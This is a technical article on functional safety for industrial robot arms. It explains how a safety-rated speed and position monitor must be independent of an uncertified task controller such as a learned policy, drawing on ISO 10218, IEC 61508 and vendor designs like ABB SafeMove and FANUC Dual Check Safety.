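# Independence between a robot's safety-rated motion monitor and the task controller it supervises

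## The controllers in a robot and the measures used to rate its safety functions

A safety-rated motion monitor is certified hardware and software that compares a robot's motion with fixed limits, such as a top speed or a boundary in space, and stops the robot when it exceeds one. It runs alongside the computers that move the robot, and it matters most when one of those computers is hard to show to be safe. The task controller, which decides what the robot does next, may be a planner, an ordinary program or a policy learned from data, and it may well be uncertified. Engineers can then base the safety claim on the monitor without changing the task controller. That claim is only as strong as the monitor's independence from the task controller. Independence roughly means that a failure in one must not cause a failure in the other, and that no single cause may make both fail.

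Functional safety is the field that deals with such devices. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, defines it as the safety that active systems achieve by using electrical, electronic or programmable technology to respond to hazardous situations. A fence around the robot also protects people, but it falls outside the definition because it neither detects anything nor acts.

### One command, from the policy to the motors

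In a hypothetical six-joint arm, a learned policy receives camera images and outputs a target angle for each joint, perhaps twenty times a second. Suppose one of those targets is bad, and so far from the arm's current position that following it promptly would sweep the tool across the workspace at a metre per second.

The target goes first to the motion controller, the robot maker's own computer. Twenty targets a second are too few for a motor to follow smoothly, so the motion controller fills the gaps with a smooth series of setpoints a few milliseconds apart. It may also limit the speed, but it does this in ordinary control software, with settings that a programmer can change and no safety rating here. It sends the setpoints over an internal network to six drives, the power electronics that feed the motors. Each drive reads its joint's angle from an encoder (a position sensor on the motor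 or joint), compares the reading with the setpoint and adjusts the motor current to reduce the difference. The motor turns the joint through a gearbox. Each joint in this arm also has a brake that springs clamp shut and an electric current holds open, so the joint locks if the current is lost.

No step along this route checks whether the motion is safe for a person standing nearby. If the motion controller passes the bad target on, the drives will carry it out accurately.

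### From the position sensors to the stop

The monitor's path begins at the position sensors. From the six joint angles, the known geometry of the arm and a stored offset for whatever tool is on the end, the monitor calculates the position *p* of a reference point on the tool, usually called the tool centre point. Two successive positions give the speed:

*v* ≈ |*p*ₖ − *p*ₖ₋₁| / Δ*t*

In the example, the monitor enforces two limits. The tool speed *v* must stay at or below 250 mm/s, and the tool must stay on the near side of a boundary plane. The tool position *p* meets the second limit if *n* · *p* ≤ *d*, where *n* is a unit vector perpendicular to the plane and *d* is the plane's distance from the robot's base. At the speed limit, the tool travels one millimetre in each 4-millisecond cycle. When the tool is one metre from the base axis, turning the base joint alone at about 14 degrees per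 second is enough to reach that limit.

The bad target fails the speed check almost at once, and the monitor triggers a stop without input from the policy or the motion controller. The monitor has to bring the arm to its safe state, usually standstill with motor power removed. Some robots cannot simply cut power, so stopping them safely is a separate problem. The arm keeps moving until the stop is complete, so an engineer has to place the boundary plane at least the stopping distance short of whatever it protects.

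These checks are narrow. An arm that presses a person's hand against a table passes both if it moves at 100 mm/s and stays on the permitted side of the plane. Other measures have to deal with contact force, sharp tools and dropped parts.

Each limit, with everything needed to enforce it, is a safety function. Lundteigen (2026), in *Machine Safety*, divides a safety function into an input device, logic and a final element, and stresses that the definition covers the whole path from end to end. According to ISO 13849-1, *Safety of machinery — Safety-related parts of control systems* (2023), the safety-related part starts where the safety input arises and ends at the output of the power control elements, such as the main contacts of a contactor (a heavy relay). A certified logic box is therefore only part of a safety function. A path that can carry out the whole function alone is called a channel.

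### Random failures, systematic failures and what diagnostics catch

A random failure comes from wear or chance, such as when a solder joint cracks or a contactor welds shut after too many operations. Engineers can estimate the rate of such failures across many identical parts. A systematic failure comes from an error in specification, design, configuration or maintenance, and it recurs whenever the same conditions do.

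A systematic failure would occur in the example arm if a technician fitted a tool 100 mm longer than the old one and forgot to update the stored offset. With the arm stretched out, the monitor would place the tool 1.0 m from the base axis when it was 1.1 m away. When the monitor calculated a speed of 250 mm/s, the tool would be moving at 275 mm/s, so the monitor would enforce the wrong limit even though every component was working perfectly. Lundteigen points out that a perfectly reliable device will not be safe if it is unfit for its purpose, and that failure-rate calculations leave out some types of failure. Standards address systematic failures mostly with rules for how people carry out specification, software development, testing and changes.

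For random failures the arithmetic is better developed. It counts only dangerous failures, the ones that would prevent the stop. A monitor that halts the robot for no reason is a nuisance, though one that may tempt people to bypass it. Diagnostic coverage (DC) is the share of the dangerous failure rate that the system's own tests detect:

DC = λ(dangerous, detected) / λ(dangerous, total)

Lundteigen gives the ISO 13849-1 bands for diagnostic coverage as none below 60%, low from 60 to 90%, medium from 90 to 99%, and high at 99% and above. The average for a channel weights each part's coverage by its failure rate, so good tests on a part that rarely fails do little to raise the average. In a worked example, a door switch has 60% coverage and a contactor 75%, but the contactor fails ten times as often, so the average is 73.6%.

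The simplified formulas that Lundteigen presents leave a failure out of the sum only if detecting it forces the machine into its safe state. If detection only turns on a warning lamp, the failure counts as undetected.

### Levels and failure rates

The bad target is a demand, an event that requires the monitor to act. Where demands come less than once a year, engineers use the probability that the function fails when a demand occurs. A robot under an uncertified policy may produce demands every day, in which case a silent failure of the monitor will soon become dangerous. The usual measure for machinery is therefore PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. Both ISO 13849-1 and IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026), known as IEC 62061, are meant for this high-demand or continuous use.

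ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions by performance level (PL), from a to e, while IEC 62061 uses safety integrity levels (SIL). PFH is the common measure for matching levels on the two scales. The first three columns of the table follow Lundteigen, and the last converts the rates into years of continuous running.

| Performance level | PFH (dangerous failures per hour) | SIL | Mean years between dangerous failures |
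|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none | 1.1 to 11 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 11 to 38 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 38 to 114 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 114 to 1,140 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 1,140 to 11,400 |

The general SIL scale goes up to SIL 4, at 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, but IEC 62061 stops at SIL 3. Lundteigen suspects this is because people interact with machines too much for human error, a source of systematic failure, to stay negligible at SIL 4.

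The PFH of a safety function is the sum of the PFHs of its sensors, logic and final elements, so an excellent logic unit cannot compensate for a poor contactor. Lundteigen explains that PFH gives engineers little guidance on how to build hardware or write software, and that a SIL fills this gap by also requiring stricter methods at higher levels.

### The rule that one fault must not lose the function

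The rating also depends on the subsystem's structure. Hardware fault tolerance (HFT) is the number of dangerous faults a subsystem can tolerate without failing. A subsystem with one sensor, one processor and one contactor has an HFT of 0. Adding a second complete channel raises the HFT to 1, provided either channel can stop the robot on its own.

ISO 13849-1 classifies structure into five Categories (B, 1, 2, 3 and 4). Category 2 is a single channel with regular testing. Category 3, the important one for robots, requires that no single fault in the safety-related parts lead to loss of the safety function. Designers normally meet this requirement with two channels that check each other. Texas Instruments' *Designing functional safety architectures for industrial robots* (2022) adds that the robot has to stay in a safe state until someone corrects the detected fault. Category 3 still allows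 for faults that the tests miss, and these can accumulate until a second one defeats the function. Category 4 addresses this with high diagnostic coverage and special attention to accumulated faults.

A safety function must meet architectural requirements even if its calculated PFH is low enough. Lundteigen describes these requirements as "brake pads" on trust in the calculations. Failure rates from a data sheet may be optimistic, and a designer who believes them may end up with too simple a system. A second channel still helps when the failure rate turns out to be wrong, at least against faults that affect one channel at a time.

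### What the robot standards require

Robot makers work to ISO's *Robotics* (2025), generally cited as ISO 10218-1, which treats the arm as an incomplete machine. Its companion, ISO 10218-2, covers the finished application, including the gripper and the surrounding cell. ISO 10218-1 has separate clauses for the example monitor's two functions, monitoring speed limits and limiting the robot's motion in software.

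Under the 2011 edition, robot safety functions had to reach PL d with Category 3, or SIL 2 with an HFT of 1. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) explains that the new edition keeps those options and adds another: PL d or SIL 2 with a PFH below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, without requiring two channels. At that limit, there would be on average one dangerous failure in about 258 years of continuous running, or nearly four a year in a fleet of a thousand robots working around the clock.

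The odd-looking number came out of years of debate, according to the trade publication ELE Times. It lies a little below the middle of the PL d band. To reach it with a single tested channel, a designer needs a mean time to dangerous failure of 62 years and diagnostic coverage of 90%. Multiplying the channel's dangerous failure rate by the 10% of failures that go undetected would give a lower figure, about 1.8 × 10⁻⁷. The tables in ISO 13849-1 give a higher one, presumably because the test equipment can fail too. The 62 years required is well above the general minimum of 30 years for Category 2 to reach PL d with the same coverage, according to the table that Lundteigen reproduces.

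Ferraro and colleagues conclude that a Category 2 design can now comply. The controller maker KEBA, writing about the draft in *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), asked whether single-channel safety would now come to robotics. Judging by the ELE Times figures, it will be demanding but achievable. "PL d" on a robot's data sheet therefore no longer implies two channels, and buyers have to check the Category separately.

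The 2025 edition also sorts robots into two classes. In Class I, the moving mass is at most 10 kg, the tool cannot exceed 250 mm/s and the arm cannot exert more than 50 N. The safety functions of Class I robots need only PL b or SIL 1. Ferraro and colleagues point out that all three limits apply to what the arm can physically do before any safety function restrains it. An arm that can move faster than 250 mm/s is therefore in Class II, which has higher requirements, even if a monitor holds it to that speed.

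For complete applications, IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by the standards committee member Matthias Umbreit, reports that ISO 10218-2 has largely dropped the blanket rule of PL d with Category 3 and now lists default levels for individual functions. The default is PL d or SIL 2 for the protective stop and for reduced speed (no more than 250 mm/s), and PL c or SIL 1 for the emergency stop. Designers may depart from a default if they do a fuller risk assessment. Both parts of ISO 10218 became harmonised standards in the EU on 7 September 2026, so a maker who follows them is legally presumed to meet the safety requirements they cover.

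### The example arm and the parts it might share

The example arm has 30 kg of moving mass and can drive its tool at 2 m/s, which puts it in Class II. Its policy sends joint targets to the motion controller and has no certificate. Its monitor enforces the 250 mm/s limit and the boundary plane, both at PL d with Category 3. The standards set 250 mm/s as the maximum for reduced speed, and the example also applies this limit during automatic work.

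None of this settles how much hardware the monitor has to itself. ISO allows the safety-related parts to be separate from the machine's control system or an integral part of it. Texas Instruments describes one layout with two external safety controllers and another with no extra safety processor at all, where one channel sits inside the robot's central computing processor and the other inside its communication processor. In an arm like the example, the monitor and the controllers could have any of these seven things in common:

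| Shared item | Use in moving the arm | Use in monitoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Encoders | Tell the drives where each joint is | Supply the angles for tool position and speed |
| Power | Feeds the controllers and drives | Feeds the monitor's logic and sensors |
| Clock | Times the setpoints | Supplies Δ*t* in the speed calculation |
| Processor | Runs the motion control software | Runs the limit checks |
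| Network | Carries targets and setpoints | Carries sensor readings and the stop signal |
| Configuration data | Arm geometry, tool offset and payload | Arm geometry, tool offset and the limits |
| Brakes | Hold the joints when the arm is parked | Hold the joints, or help to stop them, after a trip |

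## What independence means and why it lets the task controller stay uncertified

Some of the items shared in the example arm threaten the monitor more than others. If a shared power supply fails outright, the motors and the monitor both lose power, the brakes clamp and the arm stops. If the task controller and the monitor share a file with the wrong tool length, the arm goes to the wrong place and the monitor does not react, because it calculates the same wrong position. A useful definition of independence has to allow harmless shared failures like the first and rule out harmful ones like the second.

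### Cascading and common-cause failures

The clearest definition comes from ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, which defines independence as the "absence of dependent failures" between elements, where those failures could lead to the violation of a safety requirement. Dependent failures are either cascading or common-cause. A cascading failure starts in one element and makes another fail. In the example arm, a fault in the motion controller's software might overwrite the memory that holds the monitor's speed limit, changing it from 250 mm/s to 2,500 mm/s. In a common-cause failure, a single root cause, such as the wrong tool file, makes two or more elements fail without one failure causing another.

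ISO 26262 also describes two failures as dependent if the probability of both occurring together differs from the product of their separate probabilities. Designers want independence so that they can multiply the probabilities. Suppose a policy issues a dangerous command in one hour out of 100 and the monitor is out of order for one hour in 10,000. If these failures are independent, they coincide in only one hour in a million.

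Independence is defined relative to a particular safety requirement, so the same monitor can be independent of the task controller for one safety function and not for another. Suppose the task controller and the monitor both take the position of the boundary plane from the same drawing of the cell. An error in the drawing can then send the arm too far and move the monitor's plane by the same amount, so the monitor would not detect the overrun. The speed check does not use the drawing, so the error does not affect it.

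### Freedom from interference, redundancy and independent assessors

Freedom from interference is weaker than independence, because it rules out only cascading failures. A monitor with its own processor and memory that no other computer can write to may be free from interference by the task controller. But if it reads the same encoders as the drives, a wrong reading would put both in error. Freedom from interference is also required in only one direction, since the monitor must be able to override the task controller, but the task controller must not be able to disable the monitor.

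Redundancy is the number of channels that can do the same job. Two channels inside the monitor protect against a fault in one of them, but both might read their speed limit from a register that the motion controller writes. A single-channel monitor may share nothing with the task controller and still fail from a single internal fault. "Category 3" on a data sheet describes how the monitor tolerates its own faults, so a buyer has to ask separately what the monitor shares with the rest of the robot.

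Independence can also describe people. The second half of the ISO 26262 definition covers organisational separation between the parties who carry out an activity. The draft third edition of IEC 61508-1, circulated as CENELEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), has an annex of minimum independence levels for the people who verify, validate, audit and assess a safety system. A certificate from an independent body is evidence that the assessors had no stake in the design, but the monitor may still share an encoder with the task controller.

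### The conditions for leaving a control system uncertified

IEC 61508 is the general functional safety standard behind IEC 62061 and many others. Clause 7.5.2.4 of its first part deals with control systems whose failures place demands on a safety system. Omron's *Do Control Systems That Place Demands On A Safety-Related System Have To…* reproduces IEC's own summary of the four conditions under which a designer need not treat such a control system as safety-related:

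- The designer allows for a dangerous failure rate above 10⁻⁵ per hour in the control system.
- The designer demonstrates that the control system achieves the rate allowed for.
- The designer determines all its reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure modes.
- The control system is separate and independent from all safety-related systems.

If the control system cannot meet all four, it becomes a safety-related system itself and has to comply with the standard.

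The rate condition requires the designer to assume that the control system is fairly unreliable, with a dangerous failure rate of at least 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one failure in eleven years. SIL 1 starts just below that rate, so claiming a better one would mean claiming SIL 1 performance without doing the work that SIL 1 requires. A learned policy meets this condition easily, since nobody has to claim that it errs less often than that.

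Demonstrating the rate is harder. For an ordinary controller, the clause accepts operating experience from a similar application, a recognised reliability analysis or an industry database. These methods suit parts that wear out, but a policy's errors are systematic. The same inputs tend to produce the same bad output, so the error rate depends on how often those inputs occur in the robot's surroundings. The CENELEC draft states that the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified.

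Tests can still give a figure for one set of surroundings. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a policy takes 4 unsafe actions in 1,500 episodes, so the 95% upper confidence bound is 0.61% per episode. If each episode lasted a minute, the bound would be about 0.37 unsafe actions per hour after only 25 hours of testing. A designer could therefore support a claim of 0.37 per hour with little testing, but supporting a claim of 10⁻⁵ per hour with the same confidence would take some 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without one unsafe action.

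But the rate may not hold in service. ISO and IEC's technical report TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), notes that such statistics give "no hard upper bound" on the error rate. They give a confidence interval, which is valid only if the test data sufficiently resemble what the system meets in use. Yang and colleagues give an example with four kinds of situation, in which a policy succeeds 98, 95, 86 and 94% of the time. When the harder situations become more common, overall success falls from 96.2% to about 94.3%. Failures rise by half, although neither the policy nor the robot has changed.

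Buyers cannot yet rely on suppliers to close this gap. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) scored 324 large pretrained robot policies against 149 criteria for industrial use, and even the best policy met only a fraction of them.

### How the policy's error rate affects the accident rate

A wrong estimate of the policy's error rate may matter less than it seems. Suppose the monitor develops hidden dangerous faults at a rate *L*, and technicians test it fully every *T* hours and repair whatever they find. The policy produces demands at random, independently of these faults, at an average rate *w*. A hidden fault leads to an accident if a demand arrives before the next full test. An accident here means that the arm exceeds a limit and nothing stops it, whether or not anyone is hurt.

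A fault is equally likely to appear at any moment between two tests, so the time *s* remaining until the next test can be anything from 0 to *T*. The chance of at least one demand in that time is 1 − e^(−*ws*). Averaging this over all values of *s* and multiplying by *L* gives:

accident rate = *L* × [1 − (1 − e^(−*wT*)) / (*wT*)]

The table uses *L* = 10⁻⁷ per hour, the better end of PL d, and one full test a year (*T* = 8,760 hours).

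| Demands per hour (*w*) | Average time between demands | Accidents per hour | Mean years between accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 11.4 years | 4.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 27,000 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 14 months | 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 3,400 |
| 10⁻³ | 6 weeks | 8.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 1,290 |
| 0.01 | 4 days | 9.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 1,150 |
| 1 | 1 hour | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 |

When demands are rare, the accident rate is roughly *LwT*/2, so halving the policy's errors halves the accidents. Once there are several demands between tests, one arrives during almost every hidden fault, and the accident rate levels off just below *L*. A thousandfold increase in demands, from one in 11 years to one every four days, multiplies accidents by only 23. A further hundredfold increase, to one demand an hour, raises the accident rate by about 1%.

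This ceiling is the main reason the task controller can stay uncertified. The PFH calculation already assumes that an accident follows every dangerous failure of the monitor. A designer who meets the target on that basis does not need a figure for the policy's reliability, and the claim still holds even if a retrained policy errs ten times as often. Frequent errors are still a problem, because a robot that stops every hour is not much use, and repeated stops wear out contactors and brakes, which raises *L*.

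The ceiling holds only if the monitor and the policy are independent. Suppose one demand in 10,000 comes from a cause that also disables the monitor. The accident rate then gains an extra term of *w*/10,000, which is 10⁻⁶ per hour (ten times *L*) with a demand every 100 hours and 10⁻⁴ per hour (a thousand times *L*) with a demand every hour. The policy's error rate then matters again, and lowering the monitor's PFH does not reduce the extra term. Engineers use the beta factor to estimate the share of such failures between redundant channels, but correlated errors in a policy and its monitor are harder to quantify.

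### Monitors that depend on testing themselves

Many monitors also test themselves while the robot runs, and designers take credit for this through diagnostic coverage. The credit is justified only if the test finds the fault before the next demand. The simplified method in ISO 13849-1 therefore assumes at least 100 tests per demand for Category 2, the single tested channel. Alternatively, the demand itself can trigger the test, provided the test can find the fault and bring the robot to its safe state before anyone is in danger.

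The ratio matters because it determines what share of the detectable faults meet a demand before a self-test can find them. If *T* now stands for the time between self-tests, the same formula gives a share of about 0.5% at 100 tests per demand and 37% at one test per demand.

In the single-channel design from the previous section, the mean time to dangerous failure is 62 years and the diagnostic coverage is 90%. Dangerous faults then arise at 1.84 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and the tests can detect 1.66 × 10⁻⁶ of that. If the policy produces one demand an hour, the result depends heavily on how often the channel tests itself:

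| Time between self-tests | Accidents per hour | Compared with the limit of 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| 36 seconds | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ | Below |
| 1 hour | 7.9 × 10⁻⁷ | Above |
| 24 hours | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | Four times the limit, and only in the PL c range |

These figures would be somewhat worse if they included failures of the test equipment. A processor can easily check its own memory every few seconds. Contactors and brakes are harder to test, because proving that a contactor will open or a brake will hold usually means operating it, often with the arm at a standstill.

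The single-channel option in the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 therefore does not suit a learned policy well. Unless the monitor can test itself on demand, the designer has to show that the rate of demands on it stays below a hundredth of the test rate. This requires an upper bound on how often the policy errs, which is hard to establish by testing. An ordinary speed limiter in the motion controller, set a little below the monitor's limit, would reduce the number of demands, but the safety claim would then depend on a limiter that is not safety-rated. Category 3 does not have the 100-to-1 condition, because a working second channel can still stop the robot.

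### Dangerous failure modes and the hazards that remain

The condition on failure modes is harder for a learned policy to meet than the one on failure rates. Engineers can list the ways a conventional controller fails, such as an output sticking on, a setpoint freezing or an axis losing its reference position. For learned systems, however, TR 5469 says that developers typically cannot verify a model's behaviour on inputs unlike its training data, that small disturbances to an input can change the output drastically, and that classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence.

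A designer can avoid this problem by listing effects instead of causes. The example policy can only send joint angles, so the designer can assume it might send any combination of them at any moment and work out what harm the arm could do. This seems the most defensible way for a learned policy to meet the condition, but every serious kind of harm on the list then needs protection that works whatever the policy does.

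Yang and colleagues propose a simple measure of how far a design has got with this:

coverage = critical hazards with a policy-independent barrier / all critical hazards

A critical hazard is one rated intolerable in the risk assessment. A barrier is policy-independent if it can act without relying on the learned policy. Safety-rated stops, mechanical limits, interlocks and separately enforced speed or force limits all qualify.

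Suppose the example arm also has a gripper under the policy's control, and the risk assessment finds five critical hazards: a fast impact, a reach past the boundary plane, a hand crushed at low speed, a part dropped on someone, and a cut from a sharp tool. The monitor covers the impact and the reach, so coverage is 2/5, or 40%. A separate force limit that prevents crushing would raise coverage to 60%. The safety argument would still depend on the policy to prevent the dropped part and the cut.

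The measure is most useful when the policy changes, as learned policies often do. A new version of the policy may invalidate the evidence for any hazard that has no independent barrier, and require new tests. If there is a barrier, engineers mainly have to repeat their checks when the barrier, its sensors, its timing or the robot's working conditions change.

The coverage score is easy to misread because it gives every hazard the same weight and depends on how finely the assessor divides them. Splitting the reach past the plane into ten hazards, one for each part of the cell, would raise the arm's coverage from 40% to 79% without making anyone safer. "Policy-independent" is also a weaker term than "independent", because a barrier can act without the policy and still share the policy's encoders or configuration file. Yang and colleagues say that a barrier is only as dependable as the channel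 behind it, and that coverage does not measure residual risk or fitness for certification.

### Separation from the whole control system

Designers have the most influence over the condition on separation. A learned policy often runs on its own computer and sends the arm only a stream of joint targets, which separates it cleanly from the rest of the control system. But the IEC clause covers the entire control system, including the motion controller, which in the example arm is also unrated and may share hardware with the monitor. Moving the policy to a separate computer achieves little if a fault in the motion controller can still disable the monitor.

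### Learned control in current standards and EU law

TR 5469 gives an example scheme for classifying learned systems, in which a task policy's place depends on how well it is separated from the safety function. Usage levels describe the AI's role. At level A, the AI is part of the safety-related system. At level B, engineers use it only during development. At level C, it is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, and at level D, segregation and control of its behaviour prevent any effect. Technology classes describe how well engineers can assure the AI. Existing functional safety standards suffice for class I, class II needs additional methods, and no adequate methods are known for class III.

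At level D, existing standards are enough for all three classes, and the AI may continue learning in service. At level C, a class III system has no accepted route. The choice of level could therefore decide whether a large neural policy is usable, but the boundary between the two levels is not sharp. The example given for level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system, which a task policy does. The demand-rate calculation still gives a designer a good argument for level D, because changes in demand frequency do not affect the claim if the monitor's PFH already allows for constant demands. That argument is much weaker for a single-channel monitor that relies on the 100-to-1 ratio.

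*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a simpler case of level D. An AI system predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread and shows operators the result, while a conventional safety controller independently handles the emergency shutdown. The case is simpler because the AI only informs people, whereas a robot's policy issues commands that the monitor may have to stop.

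TR 5469 also covers non-AI supervisors that hold an AI system within fixed limits. Overly simple limits can restrict the system so much that it merely imitates the supervisor, which defeats the purpose of using AI. For anything with inertia, the supervisor must also act while a safe state is still reachable. Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes a project for Hitachi that built such a protective layer around a motion planner trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error. In 10,000 simulated scenarios, an arm moved a workpiece while a person entered its workspace. Each protective measure raised the share of safe runs, and combining them all raised it further. The layer sometimes stepped in when the planner would have finished safely alone, so the arm completed fewer tasks. A layer like this can reduce the demands on a safety-rated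 monitor, but success rates in simulation do not establish the monitor's PFH.

ISO and IEC are developing the report into a series of technical specifications, TS 22440. According to BSI, the British standards body, a joint working group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the series. The scope of Part 1, published in DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, expressly includes non-AI safety functions that protect a system using AI, as in the example arm. The series is unfinished, and the comment period on a committee draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed on 11 April 2026.

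IEC 61508 is also close to a new edition. Voting on the first part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC still listed it as in development in mid-November. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date. The new edition clarifies how its scope applies to AI, and its second part adds requirements on common-cause failures, according to IEC. In CENELEC's 2025 draft, the standard alone covers class I software, and the standard combined with TS 22440 covers class II software. For class III, the standard covers only the hardware that runs the software. If the final text keeps this scope, failing the separation condition could rule out a class III policy, because the policy would count as safety-related and the standard would offer no way to certify it.

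From January 2027, EU Regulation 2023/1230 on machinery requires an outside body to assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning if they perform safety functions. This rule does not cover a policy that only plans the work, as long as a conventional monitor performs the safety functions. However, if a machine has self-evolving behaviour or logic and some autonomy, its maker must still ensure that the control system does not make it act beyond its defined task and movement space. The boundary plane helps to enforce the movement space, but a monitor that checks only speed and position cannot detect whether the arm is doing the right task.

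## Separate channels: redundancy inside the monitor and separation from the controller

Two channels inside a monitor can still take their data from the computer that the monitor supervises. SafeMove, the safety-rated monitor for ABB's OmniCore robot controllers, works this way. *Functional safety and SafeMove* (2025), ABB's product manual, describes the data flow in enough detail to work out which faults SafeMove would catch.

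### The two positions that SafeMove compares

SafeMove runs on a safety controller, which ABB builds into the robot controller's main computer. The main computer also calculates the arm's path, so it does the job of the motion controller in the example arm. While the arm moves, the data flow like this:

1. The main computer calculates a commanded position for every motor. It sends this to the drives and, at the same time, to the safety controller.
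2. The drives turn the motors, and a resolver (a type of position sensor) measures how far each motor has turned.
3. The drives report the measured positions to the safety controller via the main computer, in a separate process from the commanded ones.
4. A resolver reading covers only one turn of the motor, so the safety controller keeps its own count of whole turns to work out the full position.
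5. Two processors in the safety controller each compare the measured positions with the commanded ones. They also check the arm's position and speed against the configured limits.

ABB counts the drives, motors and sensors as one channel and the commanded value as the other. This is a looser use of "channel" than a complete path from sensor to stop, because the commanded value is not a measurement and cannot stop the arm. The commanded value gives the position where the arm should be, so a large disagreement with the measured position means something has failed. The two processors protect against a fault in SafeMove's own logic. ABB claims PL d with Category 3 for SafeMove, the safety module and the robot controller together, so the rating would not apply with a different controller.

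### What the drive check and the limit check each catch

SafeMove's drive check, which ABB calls Control Error Supervision, stops the robot if a motor's measured position differs from its commanded position by more than a permitted lag. The limit check stops it if the arm moves too fast or leaves its permitted zone.

Suppose the example arm had SafeMove, and its policy sent the bad target that sweeps the tool across the workspace at a metre per second. With the arm stretched out to one metre, the base joint turns at 57 degrees per second. If the drives run 20 milliseconds behind the command, the measured angle trails by about 1.1 degrees, which is normal at that speed. The drive check finds no fault because the drives are following the command. The limit check compares the tool speed of 1,000 mm/s with the 250 mm/s limit and stops the arm. Only the limit check therefore protects against a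 bad policy, while the drive check just helps confirm that the measured positions are credible.

The drive check matters more if a drive fault makes the arm move at 200 mm/s when it should be still. That speed is within the limit, but the measured position soon moves away from the commanded one.

The table adds three possible faults in the main computer, assuming that the limit check uses the measured values. All speeds are in mm/s.

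| Event | True speed | Commanded speed SafeMove receives | Measured speed SafeMove receives | Drive check | Limit check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy sends a wild target | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | No stop | Stop |
| A drive moves the arm without a command | 200 | 0 | 200 | Stop | No stop |
| The main computer sends the drives one command and SafeMove another | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | Stop | Stop |
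| The main computer corrupts only the measured values | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | Stop | No stop |
| The main computer corrupts both sets of values in the same way | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | No stop | No stop |

Only the last event gets past both checks. A random memory error is unlikely to alter both sets of values consistently, but a software fault that kept resending old messages could make both wrong in the same way. An encoder error can also make the two positions agree falsely, because the drive relies on the same reading to control the motion. Drives usually add a counter and a checksum to each reading so that the safety controller can reject any that the main computer has delayed or altered. RISE, the Swedish research institute that certified SafeMove's safety functions, was presumably satisfied on this point. If so, the safety argument depends on how well the messages are protected, because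 the hardware is not separate.

A main-computer fault could also disrupt a controlled stop, in which the motors brake the arm along its planned path. SafeMove supervises the braking and cuts motor power within one second.

The drive check is weaker during contact work. A robot that grinds a part cannot follow its commanded path closely, so ABB lets users widen the tolerance for lag in chosen zones. With a tolerance of 10 degrees on the base joint, a tool one metre from the base axis could be 175 mm from its commanded position without causing a stop. ABB therefore bars people from the robot's working space while the wider tolerance is active, even if another SafeMove function is checking that the robot stands still. This restriction matters for learned policies because contact-heavy tasks are one of the main reasons to use them.

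ABB also supplies SafeMove Assistant, a speed limiter that is not safety-rated. It reads the active safety limits and plans the arm's path to stay within them. By default it plans for 96% of the speed limit, or 240 mm/s in the example arm. It does not account for corrections added downstream of the path planner, and ABB warns that violations are more likely with Externally Guided Motion, an interface that lets an outside computer steer the arm as it moves. A learned policy would probably use such an interface, so it would get the least help from the Assistant and rely more on SafeMove to enforce the limits.

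### Two processors in one cabinet, or a separate safety controller

FANUC, a Japanese robot maker, puts more weight on duplicate processing. According to FANUC's *Dual Check Safety Function Operator's Manual* (2012), two independent processors in the robot controller check the speed and position of the motors and cross-check each other's data. The processors can cut motor power through two independent channels, and regular self-tests check for hidden faults before they accumulate. The system uses only the position sensors already built into the motors. FANUC still offers Dual Check Safety on its current R-50iA controllers.

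The position and speed checks are rated PL d, Category 3. FANUC gives a PFH below 8.76 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, or less than one dangerous failure in about 1,300 years. That figure alone would put the checks in the PL e band.

"Independent" here describes how FANUC's two processors relate to each other, not whether either of them also runs the motion software.

FANUC stores the monitor's safety parameters in a separate memory area, which the controller checks for corruption and users cannot change directly. To change them, a technician edits the ordinary settings, enters a four-digit code to copy them to the safety area, confirms the values that the controller reads back, restarts the controller and tests the function. A stray write to the ordinary settings therefore cannot raise the monitor's speed limit from, for example, 250 to 2,500 mm/s.

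However, normal motion control also uses some of the copied data, including the mastering data (the calibration that relates a motor reading to a joint angle). If a technician enters a wrong mastering value and copies it, the motion software and the monitor will have the same error. The monitor keeps using the old value until someone copies a new one. An alarm prompts the technician to copy it, but FANUC warns that this alarm is not a safety function.

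Another option is to move the monitor out of the robot controller. Kendrion's *Robotics Safety Architecture* advertises a separate safety controller that checks position, speed, force and up to 20 zones for robots of any make with up to nine axes. Its cycles can be as short as 2 ms, during which the example arm would travel 4 mm at its top speed of 2 m/s. Safety-rated drives send it joint data over EtherCAT, an industrial network, using a safety protocol that protects each message from end to end. The readings may still share a cable with ordinary motion commands, but a faulty motion controller could not change them unnoticed unless the protocol's checks also failed.

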